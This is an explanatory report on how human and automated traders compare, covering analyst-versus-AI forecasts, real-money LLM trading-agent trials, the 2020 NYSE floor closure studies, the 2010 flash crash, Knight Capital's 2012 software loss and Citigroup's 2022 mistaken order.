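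Kahneman and Klein did not expect people to develop real skill at forecasting individual shares. In *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2022) compared 948,054 forecasts of share prices 12 months ahead, made by 11,341 professional analysts, with those of an AI model. The model made its forecast for the same share at the same time, using company accounts, industry and economic data and the text of company reports, but not the analysts' forecasts.

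The published version appeared in 2024. *Why Man + Machine Adds Up to Better Stock Picks* (2024), from Maryland Smith Research at the university of one of the researchers, reports that the AI was closer to the true price than the analysts in 54.5% of cases. The margin is small, and the researchers wrote in the draft that they had kept improving the model until it beat the analysts overall, so the comparison was not neutral. It is more useful for showing where each side did well.

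The AI did best when a company had published a great deal of information. Analysts did best on small companies with rarely traded shares and on companies whose value lies in things like research and staff rather than buildings and machines. They also did better when competition in an industry was changing quickly or the company was at risk of failing. In the report's terms, the machine was better with many variables and people were better with novelty. Analysts at large brokerage firms, who have more research support, were also more likely to beat the AI.

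Some of the AI's advantage came from the analysts' biases. The researchers used a second program to predict each analyst's bias and remove it. In the draft, this closed 69% of the gap between the analysts' win rate against the AI and an even 50%. In the published figures, it raised their win rate from 45.5% to 46.5%, closing only about 22% of the gap. The correction helped in both versions, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

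When the researchers added the analysts' forecasts to the AI's information, the combined model beat the AI alone in 54.8% of cases, according to the asset manager Alpha Architect. It also avoided about 90% of the analysts' extreme errors and 40% of the AI's. This is evidence of synergy, but a machine combined the two, so the result doesn't show that a person who sees the AI's forecast will use it well.

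The draft offers some evidence on that from satellite images of shops' car parks, which hint at sales before a company reports them. Data companies began selling these data for different firms at different times. The draft uses a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group over the same period. Analysts covering the affected firms improved relative to the AI, but mainly if their employers had been hiring people with AI skills.

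On paper, a portfolio that bought shares the AI rated more highly than the typical analyst did, and bet against the others, earned between 0.75% and 1.14% a month more than its exposure to common sources of risk would explain. A real fund might have earned less, because trading small companies' shares is expensive and large purchases move the price.

### Funds run by rules and funds run by people

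Systematic hedge funds trade by rules with little daily intervention, while discretionary funds leave decisions to managers. Campbell Harvey, a finance professor who advises the investment firm Man Group, and three of its staff compared the two kinds in *Man vs. Machine* (2017). They sorted funds by words such as "algorithm" and "system" in their descriptions. Between 1996 and 2014, the two kinds performed about equally well after adjusting for volatility and common sources of risk. Man Group runs systematic funds, so it had an interest in showing that investors were wrong to avoid them, though the paper claimed only that they did about as well as discretionary funds.

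The comparison between systematic and discretionary hedge funds only partly separates machines from human judgement, because people write a systematic fund's rules and decide when to change them, and discretionary managers use computers for research. Hedge funds also choose whether to report their results to databases, and those doing badly may stop.

A study of investment funds by Abis, cited by Liaudinskas, found that algorithmic managers could learn from more information than human managers but were less flexible in recessions. Cao and colleagues found a similar pattern for companies in distress.

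### Language models as traders

Since 2025, several groups have tested large language models, the technology behind chatbots, as traders. Unlike older trading programs, these models can read news and follow instructions in ordinary language. Academic researchers built StockBench, which replays recent market data, and LiveTradeBench, which uses live prices. The company Nof1 ran Alpha Arena, a public contest with real money.

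The largest record comes from *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), which describes two systems run by DX Research Group. In DX Terminal Pro, members of the public put real cryptocurrency into 3,505 accounts, and an agent using the model Qwen3 decided about every five minutes whether to buy, sell or wait. The agents traded 12 "memecoins", which are highly speculative tokens. In the second system, DXAP, users' agents bet on the prices of about 100 assets with borrowed money.

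| Test | Traders | Period | Benchmark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StockBench | Models including GPT-5 and Claude 4, simulated money | March to June 2025 | Buying large American shares and holding them | Most struggled to beat it |
| LiveTradeBench | 21 models, simulated money | 50 days in 2025 | Each other | General chatbot rankings did not predict trading results |
| Alpha Arena | 6 models with $10,000 each, real money | 17 days in late 2025 | Each other | Two gained (22% and 5%), four lost between 31% and 63% |
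| DX Terminal Pro | 3,505 agents, real money | 21 days in early 2026 | None | 16.2% finished in profit |
| DXAP | 117 agents, mostly simulated money | One week in August 2026 | Ordinary traders on the same exchange | 15% of agents in profit, 53% of people's accounts |

Only the last test compares the models with people. Over the final four days, DXAP's agents also won a smaller share of their trades than the human traders did, 41% against 50%. The human traders may have been better than average, because the researchers drew their sample from the exchange's leaderboard. But the agents also had an advantage, because their simulated trades never moved the price. Even without fees, the agents would have lost about $148,000 between them.

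In DX Terminal Pro, the median account kept about 49% of its value, but owners as a group withdrew 92% of the cryptocurrency they had put in, so either a few accounts must have done very well or the larger ones must have lost much less than the smaller ones. The results depended on the owners as well as the model, because owners set limits on risk and trade size and could write instructions. The 87 owners who used only the settings and never wrote to their agents did better than any other group, with 41% in profit, though they may have differed from the others in other ways.

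Many of the failures in DXAP were in managing risk. The typical language-model agent borrowed the same amount relative to its stake in calm and volatile markets, because the user's risk setting largely determined how much it borrowed. When the researchers recalculated past trades, replacing the agents' exits with a fixed rule that sold after a 2% loss or a 4% gain, the average result improved by 0.39% per trade. None of the rules they tried made the agents profitable.

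The researchers also tested three newer models, including Claude Fable 5, on 416 situations recorded from the live system in June 2026. The models chose about equally well. Claude Fable 5 was more consistent when given the same situation again, but its choices were no more profitable, and it cost about 25 times as much to run as one of the others. The test covered only seven days of market data, and stronger models have come out since.

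Language models may also show the disposition effect, which the Copenhagen algorithms avoided. Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, filled simulated markets with agents based on 14 models and found a strong disposition effect. They suggest that the models absorbed it from human writing. Price bubbles were smaller when instructions discouraged particular habits and larger when instructions encouraged them. Unlike the older algorithms, which would have had this bias only if a programmer had deliberately written it in, a language model has it unless somebody instructs or trains it otherwise.

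### Why the results are hard to read

Alpha Arena's 17 days were too short to tell skill from luck. Suppose six traders have no skill, and each one's account typically rises or falls by 10% a day, which is plausible when trading cryptocurrency with borrowed money. After 17 days, an account will typically be up or down by about 41%. If the traders' results are independent, the chance that at least one of them is up by 22% or more, as Alpha Arena's winner was, is nearly 90%. Luck takes a long time to average out even for an ordinary fund. If a manager beats the market by an average of 5 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 15 points, it takes about 36 years for the average to stand two standard errors above zero.

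Barton and colleagues measured the role of luck directly. When agents with identical instructions started 15 minutes apart, one lost $88 and the other gained $21. Many trades on the same day also depend on the same market movement, so a thousand trades in a week provide much less evidence than they seem to.

Fees can make a skilled trader look incompetent. DX Terminal Pro deliberately charged 2.3% on each trade. An agent that used its whole account to buy a token and then sold it all, 15 times over, would lose half its money in fees even if prices never moved. A paper portfolio with no fees looks better than a real one would.

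Leaked data is a particular problem with language models. A model trained on news from 2024 may contain information about which shares rose that year, so a test on 2024 prices partly measures its memory. StockBench avoids this by testing models on a period after their training data ended, and live tests avoid it altogether. But live tests run in real time, so tests that avoid leaked data are usually short.

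### Why an edge shrinks

A trading method can also stop making money because other traders discover the same pattern. Suppose a program finds that a certain kind of announcement tends to lift a share from $100 to $102 over the next day, so its owner buys at $100 and sells at $102. Once other traders find the pattern, their buying pushes the price to $101.50 within minutes of the announcement. Buying at that price leaves a gain of only 50 cents a share, so a trader whose costs are 60 cents a share loses money, even though the forecast is as accurate as before. Asparouhova and colleagues mention signs that profits from very fast trading have gradually eroded in this way.

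When many traders copy a method, it can also start to lose them money. On 1 March 2026, 1,544 of the agents in DX Terminal Pro bought the same token within an hour. They all used the same model and received much the same information. Of the 908 agents that had bought the token on its launch day, 82 still held it when the researchers checked, and 89% of those 82 were losing money.

Kaplan's Sniper won a contest between trading programs at the Santa Fe Institute in the early 1990s, beating much more complicated programs. It stayed out of the market until the best buying and selling prices had almost met, or until time was running out, and then took the best offer if it was profitable. *Studies of interactions between human traders and algorithmic trading systems* explains that Sniper relied on the other traders to find a sensible price. In a market made up only of Snipers, none of them posts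 an offer until just before the close.

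## The 2020 closure of the New York Stock Exchange floor

On 23 March 2020, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) closed its trading floor because two people there had tested positive for COVID-19. Electronic trading continued, whereas earlier closures, such as the one after the attacks of 11 September 2001, had stopped all trading. Researchers could therefore study what a market loses when human traders leave.

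### What people still did on the floor

By 2020, about 80% of trading on the NYSE was electronic, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange's Trading Floor* (2020). The number of floor brokers, who trade for clients such as investment funds, had fallen from about 2,000 to a few hundred over a few decades. The floor's other traders, the designated market makers, must keep trading orderly in the shares the NYSE assigns to them, and during the day they do this mostly with algorithms.

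People had more to do in the opening and closing auctions, which collect orders and fill them all at one price, where supply meets demand. Funds use the closing price to value their holdings. If investors want to buy a million shares at the close at any price, and others want to sell 700,000, the price will jump unless somebody finds 300,000 more. A broker may have a client who would sell 200,000 at a slightly higher price, and the market maker can sell the other 100,000 from its own holdings.

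Brokers could also enter, change or cancel a "D-Order" until ten seconds before the 4 pm close, while ordinary investors had to submit their closing orders by 3:50 pm (Hu and Murphy, 2020, *Vestigial Tails?*). D-Orders made up about a third of closing auction volume, and until 3:55 pm NYSE left them out of the order information it published.

Market makers could run an auction electronically unless the price had moved too far or the volume was too large. In February 2020, they ran 57% of closing auctions electronically, but only 5.5% of those for companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, according to the exchange's filing to its regulator (NYSE, 2021). People therefore ran the closing auctions for nearly all the biggest stocks, partly because the rules required it.

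When the floor closed, NYSE relaxed those limits, and the market makers took part in auctions electronically from elsewhere. Brokers could not trade, and D-Orders disappeared. The closure therefore allows a comparison of people and machines working together with machines that had much less human help, but not with machines alone. The work involved three of the four kinds of complexity: other parties who react, little time during the auctions, and the novelty of a pandemic.

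### Separating the closure from the pandemic

In *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2025) used the closure as a natural experiment, an outside event that affects one group but not a similar one. They compared a treated group of NYSE-listed stocks with a control group of comparable stocks on Nasdaq, which has no trading floor.

Studies of the closure needed a control group because the whole market was in turmoil. The VIX, an index of how much traders expect share prices to swing, averaged 14 in January 2020. It reached 83 on 16 March and 62 on the day the floor closed, then averaged 41 in April, according to *The NYSE Trading Floor Reopened* (2020), a report by SIFMA, a trade association for brokers and banks. Spreads usually widen when prices swing, because quotes go out of date faster.

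In an invented example, the average spread on NYSE stocks falls from 16 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) before the closure to 14 afterwards. Closing the floor seems to have helped. But over the same weeks, the spread on the Nasdaq stocks falls from 18 to 15. The difference-in-differences estimate is the NYSE change minus the Nasdaq change:

(14 − 16) − (15 − 18) = 1 basis point

NYSE spreads fell by 2 basis points, but they would probably have fallen by 3 if the floor had stayed open, so the closure raised them by 1. An investor who pays half the spread would therefore pay an extra $5 on a $100,000 purchase.

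The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the closure, even if they started at different levels. The result can also depend on whether researchers measure the change in basis points or percentages. Suppose NYSE spreads fell from 10 to 9 basis points and Nasdaq spreads fell from 30 to 28. The closure would look harmful in basis points, because NYSE spreads fell by less, but helpful in percentages, because NYSE spreads fell by 10% and Nasdaq spreads by about 7%.

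Brogaard and colleagues found that spreads and pricing errors increased for NYSE stocks relative to the control stocks. Pricing errors measure how far trading pushes a price away from an estimate of the share's underlying value. *Not so fast, robots* (2023), a press release from Roesch's university, the University at Buffalo, puts the increase in pricing errors at 2–6%. A share that was typically 5 cents away from its estimated value would then be 5.1 to 5.3 cents away. The study measured how well the market worked, not whether people traded better than programs, so it does not show that humans are "still the best stock traders", as the release calls them.

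The floor reopened in two stages. On 26 May, about 80 brokers returned, a quarter of the usual number, while market makers kept working remotely. Some market makers followed in mid-June. Brogaard and colleagues compared the two stages to investigate how the floor affects the market. If only the brokers' services mattered, the market should have recovered in May, whereas any benefit from having market makers there in person could appear only in June. They suggest meeting in person helps people pass on valuable information that algorithms lack. Roesch also thinks brokers get better results because clients can give them some freedom in how to trade.

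### How far to trust the estimate

The control stocks are the weakest part of the design. Nasdaq lists more technology companies, while the NYSE's listings include Boeing, General Motors and Coca-Cola. Hu and Murphy point out that many NYSE companies may have faced longer disruption to their supply chains, which would have made their shares harder to value and widened their spreads even if the floor had stayed open. Choosing Nasdaq stocks of similar size and price would not fully solve this problem. The reopenings reduce the concern somewhat, because an unrelated shock could explain the results only if it faded just as people returned.

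There was also only one closure. The many stocks in the study all lost the floor on the same day, so another event that hit NYSE companies harder that week could have affected them all.

Market makers worked remotely again from 28 December 2020 to 22 January 2021. NYSE's *DMMs Return to the Floor (and to Auctions)* (2021) reports that after they came back, the prices set in auctions that restarted trading after a halt were closer to the prices that followed. But this comparison has no control group, and volatility rose at the same time.

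An older comparison between two exchanges also favours floor traders. Venkataraman's *Automated Versus Floor Trading* estimated that trading on the automated Paris exchange around 1997 cost 14 basis points more than trading in New York, after adjusting for differences between the stocks. But the exchanges differed in more than automation, and trading systems have changed a great deal since.

NYSE published its own analysis in 2020, and had a commercial reason to defend the floor. According to Hu and Murphy, the exchange reportedly earned $149 million from auction fees in 2018, more than half of its trading revenue. They estimate that D-Orders, which cost more than ordinary closing orders, brought in between $52 million and $101 million. NYSE averaged spreads across all American companies worth more than $500 million and found that, early in the sell-off, NYSE-listed stocks had spreads 46%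 narrower than Nasdaq-listed ones. The Congressional Research Service reports that NYSE's researchers found wider spreads after the floor closed.

*Are Designated Market Makers Better in Stressed Markets?* (Mackintosh, 2020), by Nasdaq's chief economist, reached the opposite conclusion. It covered only S&P 500 companies and gave more weight to heavily traded ones. By this measure, Nasdaq had the narrower spreads. Each exchange had chosen a method that favoured its own stocks. NYSE objected that five giant companies, including Apple and Amazon, made up more than 40% of Nasdaq's weighted sample.

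Mackintosh's figures still give some support to the case for the floor. Ahead of the daily close, Nasdaq's spreads were 13% lower than NYSE's while the floor was open and 25% lower after it shut, so NYSE spreads rose by about 16% relative to Nasdaq's. Around the opening, though, Nasdaq's advantage shrank from 48% to 38%, so NYSE spreads fell by about 16% relative to Nasdaq's. Both comparisons use data from March alone, with only about a week of trading after the closure.

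When NYSE later sought to keep the relaxed limits permanently, it gave its regulator evidence that electronic auctions worked well. It reported that market makers had run 91% of closing auctions electronically between July and October 2020, and that the average gap between the closing price and the prices of the previous two minutes had fallen from 0.82 times a stock's spread in February to 0.69 times. The floor was partly open by then and NYSE used no control group, so this doesn't refute Brogaard and colleagues' findings, but it does suggest that many of the auctions people had run by hand did not need to be run that way.

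### The closing auction without brokers

Hu and Murphy found that much of the closing auction improved when the brokers left. They also compared S&P 500 companies listed on NYSE and Nasdaq from 2011 to 2018, before the closure. Shortly before 3:55, NYSE's published forecast of the closing price was off by more than 1% on average, against about 0.1% on Nasdaq. About two-thirds of the last-minute price change on NYSE reversed by the next morning, compared with about a quarter on Nasdaq. A price change that reverses quickly probably reflects a temporary shortage of buyers or sellers rather than news about the company.

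They then used the closure and reopening in a difference-in-differences analysis of their own.

| NYSE compared with Nasdaq | After the floor closed | After it reopened |
|---|---|---|
| Share of final auction volume matched by 3:55 | Up 28 percentage points | Down 29 points |
| Error in the 3:55 forecast of the closing price | Down by over 100 basis points | Up by about 100 |
| Gap between the last ordinary trade and the closing price | Up 4.0 basis points | Down 1.9 |

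The first two rows are less impressive than they look because, without D-Orders, investors had to commit themselves by 3:50, which was bound to make the early information more complete. This helps people who rely on the forecast, but it does not necessarily improve the final price.

The measure in the third row bears directly on the final price, and it got worse after the closure. The gap narrowed by only half when the floor reopened, so Hu and Murphy suspect that the pandemic caused part of it. In this draft, they found no significant change in the overnight reversals. The abstract of the published version of *Vestigial Tails?* more confidently attributes the stronger reversals to NYSE's auction design and cites the closure as evidence.

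NYSE also claimed that combining people and machines was especially valuable in turbulent markets. Hu and Murphy tested the auction on the four days a year when several kinds of share contract expire together and closing orders surge. NYSE's forecasts became much less accurate on those days, while Nasdaq's barely changed. They argue that ordinary traders were reluctant to compete with brokers who had better information and a later deadline.

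The two studies disagree about the auctions, since Roesch finds that auction quality also worsened during the closure. Their findings for the rest of the day are compatible. Hu and Murphy suggest that brokers' privileges at the close may partly subsidise market-making firms that also have floor brokers and must quote narrow spreads all day. Investors could then gain from the floor during ordinary trading but lose from it at the close.

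### Treasury bonds after they go out of fashion

Another study compared human and electronic brokers in the same market. The US Treasury regularly issues new bonds of each length. Traders call the latest one "on the run" and trade it heavily. When the next one is issued, the old bond goes "off the run" and its trading volume drops by more than 90%, although the government still owes the same payments on it.

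Barclay, Hendershott and Kotz (2004), in *Automation versus Intermediation*, studied how bond dealers trade with each other through brokers. Some brokers ran electronic systems that matched orders automatically, while others took orders by telephone and charged higher commissions. Neither kind normally bought or sold for itself. Electronic brokers handled 80% of the trading in on-the-run bonds and 12% in off-the-run ones (81% and 12% in the version published in 2006).

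The researchers explain this with a model in which traders weigh commission against the time it takes to find someone to trade with. Suppose each minute of waiting costs a dealer $10, and the commission is $20 for an electronic broker and $60 for a telephone broker. For a popular bond, the electronic system finds a match in one minute and the telephone broker in half a minute, so the total cost is $30 electronically and $65 by telephone. For a rarely traded bond, the electronic system takes 20 minutes and the telephone broker eight, so telephoning is cheaper, at $140 rather than $220.

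Telephone brokers find matches faster because they have "market color", the traders' term for informal knowledge of who wants to buy or sell. A dealer who wants to buy a very large amount usually shows only part of the order, to avoid moving the price. A broker who takes the order by telephone can ask whether there is more, and the dealer may admit that there is, trusting the broker to tell only somebody with a similarly large amount to sell. The electronic systems had added ways to hide part of an order or negotiate its size, but dealers still took difficult trades to human brokers.

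Changes in volatility, economic news, trade size and the identity of the traders did not explain the shift. Larger trades were also less likely to go through electronic brokers. The study measures where dealers chose to trade, not the prices they got. But the dealers were paying higher commissions with their own firms' money, so they presumably got something in return. The data are more than 20 years old, and today's electronic systems may find matches that the earlier ones missed.

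### Thin markets and private information

Private information can concern what an asset is worth or who wants to trade it. Most thinly traded shares involve both kinds, because small companies attract few traders and publish less. But when a Treasury bond goes off the run, nobody gains inside knowledge of its payments, so the shift to telephone brokers suggests that knowing who wants to trade is enough to make people useful.

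This would also suggest that floor brokers matter most when buyers and sellers are hard to find. On the day the brokers returned, shares in Hertz and LATAM Airlines opened late after trading halts, and NYSE reported that brokers handled more than 27% of the volume in each of those auctions. The exchange chose both examples itself. Hu and Murphy's sample, by contrast, includes only S&P 500 companies, whose shares are easy to trade, so it could miss benefits that brokers provide for smaller companies.

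Private knowledge of orders also puts other traders at a disadvantage. NYSE's brokers received updates on closing orders from 2 pm, nearly two hours before the public. Hu and Murphy suggest that publishing D-Orders with all other closing orders would reduce the brokers' advantage while keeping the flexibility that clients pay for. But some clients may use D-Orders because they stay hidden until 3:55, just as a bond dealer tells a telephone broker what it would not post on a screen.

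Some of the brokers' value comes from the late deadline rather than from their judgement. Since August 2025, they have entered all D-Orders through software that automates the process. Lichoulas (2025) found in *NYSE Closing Auction* that the share of these orders arriving in the last ten seconds before the deadline rose from 4.45% to 13.4% as brokers adopted the software over the previous year. D-Orders now account for about 60% of the order volume going into the close.

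## The 2010 flash crash and the Knight Capital loss

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, buyers withdrew from the American stock market and share prices fell by 5–6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. Two years later, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a botched software update. In both cases, programs traded faster than the people responsible for them could work out what was happening.

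### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, which regulate American futures and shares. It traces the crash to the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index and was then worth about $55,000. Investors who own many shares often sell E-minis to protect themselves against a fall in the whole market.

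Worries about Greece's debts had already unsettled traders that day. By 2:30 pm, the orders waiting to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

| New York time | What happened to the E-mini |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | A fund group starts a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 contracts they have just bought, and the price falls about 3% |
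| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts, and the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's computers pause trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then recovers |
| About 2:51 | The selling program finishes |

Officials identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, a fund manager in Kansas, according to a *New York Times* article quoted in the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010). The firm used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price, though it could have asked a broker to find buyers or entered the orders by hand. For an earlier sale of similar size, it had combined manual orders with programs that took account of price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell in the earlier sale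 and 20 minutes in this one.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, probably bought many of the first contracts. They rarely hold more than three or four thousand contracts, so they soon began to sell. There were few other buyers, so the high-frequency traders traded largely with each other. In 14 seconds they traded 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. Trading was heavy, but the orders waiting to buy had dropped to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

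During the five-second pause, traders could enter and cancel orders, but no trades took place. Selling pressure eased somewhat, and buyers came back.

### How the selling fed on itself

*Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), a blog post published soon after the official findings, attributes the crash to a feedback loop in which the program's sales raised trading volume and the higher volume made the program sell faster.

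On their own, the program's sales would have sped up its selling by only about 10%. Suppose other traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute and the program sells 9% of the previous minute's volume. It sells 900 contracts in its first minute, which raises the total to 10,900, so it sells 981 in the next. It then sells 988 and settles at 989 a minute.

The loop becomes much stronger if other traders quickly resell what they buy. Suppose each contract the program sells changes hands another five times within the minute. The first 900 sales then add 5,400 to the volume. The program sells 9% of 15,400, or 1,386, in the next minute and 1,648 in the one after, and it settles at about 1,957, more than double its starting rate. If each contract trades *k* times in all, sales in minute *t* are:

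*S*(*t*) = 0.09 × (10,000 + *k* × *S*(*t* − 1))

The program's sales per minute settle at 900/(1 − 0.09*k*). If *k* is 12 or more, the program instead sells faster every minute until it has finished. The feedback therefore needed both the 9% rule and the fast traders' reselling.

Tying sales to volume is normally sensible, because a busy market can absorb more selling. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause and the remaining 40,000 in the five or six minutes after it, while the price was recovering. The faster selling did not push the price down once buyers had returned, so the shortage of buyers seems to have mattered at least as much as the program's speed.

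### From futures to shares

Some traders make money from small gaps between related prices. As the E-mini fell, they bought it and sold the shares in the index, which spread the fall to the stock market.

Many of the firms that quote share prices had programs that stopped trading automatically when prices moved too far, so that staff could check what was happening. The staff had to judge whether their data were wrong, whether the exchanges would later cancel trades, and whether there had been a disaster they had not yet heard about. Some firms went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen nearly tenfold, and they could keep up with only some of their shares. A significant number of firms withdrew completely.

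Investors who had told their brokers to sell at any price then found almost no buyers. Some sold shares at one cent and other investors bought at $100,000, because market makers had posted absurd prices to meet an obligation to quote at all times. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 pm, so sales at half price were not cancelled. Most shares were back to sensible prices by about 3 pm, and over 98% of the shares traded in those 20 minutes were traded within 10% of their 2:40 price.

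Each program did roughly what its owner had designed it to do. The selling program followed its 9% target, the high-frequency traders kept their holdings small, and the market makers' programs stopped when prices moved sharply. A firm that tested any one of them alone would probably have found no fault. The danger came from how the programs reacted to each other, so quickly that people had little time to step in.

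All four kinds of complexity were present that afternoon, but the crash is a poor test of machines against people because a person chose the program and its settings. The closest comparison is the firm's own earlier sale, which people and programs carried out together over several hours. That was a single sale on a different day, perhaps in a calmer market.

### Who bought and who sold

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used confidential records that identify the account behind every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by behaviour. They labelled the 16 accounts that traded constantly but kept small positions on the first three days "high-frequency traders", and about 190 less active accounts with the same pattern "market makers". Accounts that mostly bought or mostly sold over a day were "fundamental" buyers and sellers.

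In the minutes before the crash, fundamental sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than fundamental buyers bought. The high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts and the market makers never more than 1,500, so neither group could have absorbed the difference. Most of the excess contracts went to traders who were probably selling shares at the same time.

The high-frequency traders responded to price changes much as they had on the previous three days, while the market makers' response changed. The high-frequency traders sold heavily in the last minutes before the pause, whereas the market makers kept what they had bought until afterwards. If the high-frequency traders made the fall worse, they did so by trading as they usually did. In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that these traders had not caused the crash but had contributed to it by getting ahead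 of slower participants. The published version is more cautious, because prices and traders' holdings affect each other and the statistics cannot separate the two effects.

The official findings relied partly on an early version of this analysis, and all four researchers had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors. The two accounts therefore don't independently confirm each other.

Kyle also studied several crashes with Anna Obizhaeva, including some from before electronic trading. *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, a summary of that study, argues that very large sales can be expected to move prices a long way even in liquid markets, and that selling quickly probably adds a further, temporary fall. On this view, the size of the order would have hurt the market even if a human broker had handled it, though less.

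Menkveld and Yueshen blame the way trading is split between markets. Their paper, also called *The Flash Crash*, offers suggestive evidence that traders stopped linking the E-mini with the fund that tracks the same index. If so, the seller could reach only the buyers in one market. They also dispute the data firm Nanex's claim that the program only posted offers and waited for buyers, because they found that half its orders were market orders, which trade immediately at the best price available.

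In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with using a program to place large sell orders that he meant to cancel, so that the market appeared to have more sellers than it did. He pleaded guilty the following year. Authorities said his orders made up at least a fifth of all waiting sell orders at times on 6 May. But he switched the program off shortly before the steepest part of the fall, so his orders could have weakened the market without directly causing that part.

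These explanations are mostly compatible. Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*, his statement as a CFTC commissioner, concluded that there was "no one culprit".

### Trading halts since 2010

The pause in the E-mini encouraged regulators to extend automatic halts to individual shares. PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* explains that the first rule stopped trading in an S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price moved 10% or more within five minutes. Since 2013, exchanges have instead blocked trades outside a band around the share's recent average price. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

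The new rule was severely tested on 24 August 2015, when prices dropped sharply at the opening. SEC staff counted 1,278 trading halts in 471 shares and funds that day. A fund's value depends on the shares it owns, so traders struggled to price the funds while many of those shares were not trading. Some funds fell much further than their holdings and were halted repeatedly.

A halt in one market can also unsettle another. In October 2016, the pound fell by about 9% against the dollar within minutes in early Asian trading. A Chicago exchange paused trading in sterling futures, but banks kept trading the currency itself. A review published by the Bank for International Settlements suggested that the pause may have worsened the fall, because some dealers relied on the futures price and withdrew from the currency market when they lost it.

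Halts of the whole stock market have worked more smoothly. They stop all trading in American shares for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, which happened four times in March 2020. A group led by the exchanges later concluded that the halts had worked as intended and calmed the market. However, the exchanges were judging their own rules, and on three of the four days the index closed below the level that had triggered the halt. This does not prove that the halts failed, because the pandemic was a real reason for prices to fall. In 2010, by contrast, buyers needed only a few seconds to return.

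### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Halting trading in a share does little to help a firm whose own software is out of control. Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings, describes what went wrong.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller pieces and sent them to the exchanges. The NYSE was about to launch a new programme for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote new code so that its customers could take part. The code reused a software switch that had once turned on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. Knight did not require a second person to check the work.

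On 1 August, the switch turned on Power Peg in the eighth server. Power Peg had originally counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg. If a customer ordered 500 shares, the server would now buy 500 and then keep sending orders for more.

In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost an average of about $10 million a minute. A person sending one mistaken order every ten seconds would have sent 270 in that time.

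Knight's staff had several chances to prevent the loss. From about 8 am, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

When the market opened, senior staff saw large holdings building up in one account, but they could not quickly tell where the shares came from because the account collected them from several sources. The monitoring screen did not display account limits or sound an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked that limit to anything that could block orders.

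Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers then began to run Power Peg too. With hindsight, they should have disconnected the router before looking for the cause.

Knight had received a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault without asking whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that the August 2012 losses nearly bankrupted the firm. Knight merged with a rival in July 2013.

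### Citigroup's mistaken order, 2 May 2022

People also make costly mistakes, and automatic limits can catch them. On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion.

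The software made the mistake harder to notice. The trader checked one figure on the screen, which should have shown the order's value. Because a data feed had failed, the program multiplied the 58 million units by a default price of minus one and showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected.

A single pop-up window then listed 711 warnings, only 18 of which were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning that could be overridden and clicked "OK" on a final box that showed the value as about $196 billion.

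| Part of the $444 billion order | Value |
|---|---|
| Stopped by limits the trader could not override | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the trading system | $7 billion |
| Suspended by automatic controls after trading began | $163 billion |
| Still available to trade when the trader cancelled | $24.6 billion |
| Sold on European exchanges | $1.4 billion |

Automatic controls stopped about 94% of the order by value. The trading program further limited the damage by spreading the sales over the whole day. Even so, Citigroup sold 24 times as much as the trader had intended. Within five minutes, an index of European shares was down just over 4% from its previous close. The bank lost $48 million.

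The rest got through because of how people had set the controls. Citigroup's London desk had no limit on the total value of a group of orders. Its New York desk had one that would have blocked the whole sale. Another control suspended trading in a share once its price had moved 15%. Staff had raised this threshold from 5% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and never reviewed it. Citigroup put it back to 5% four days after the error.

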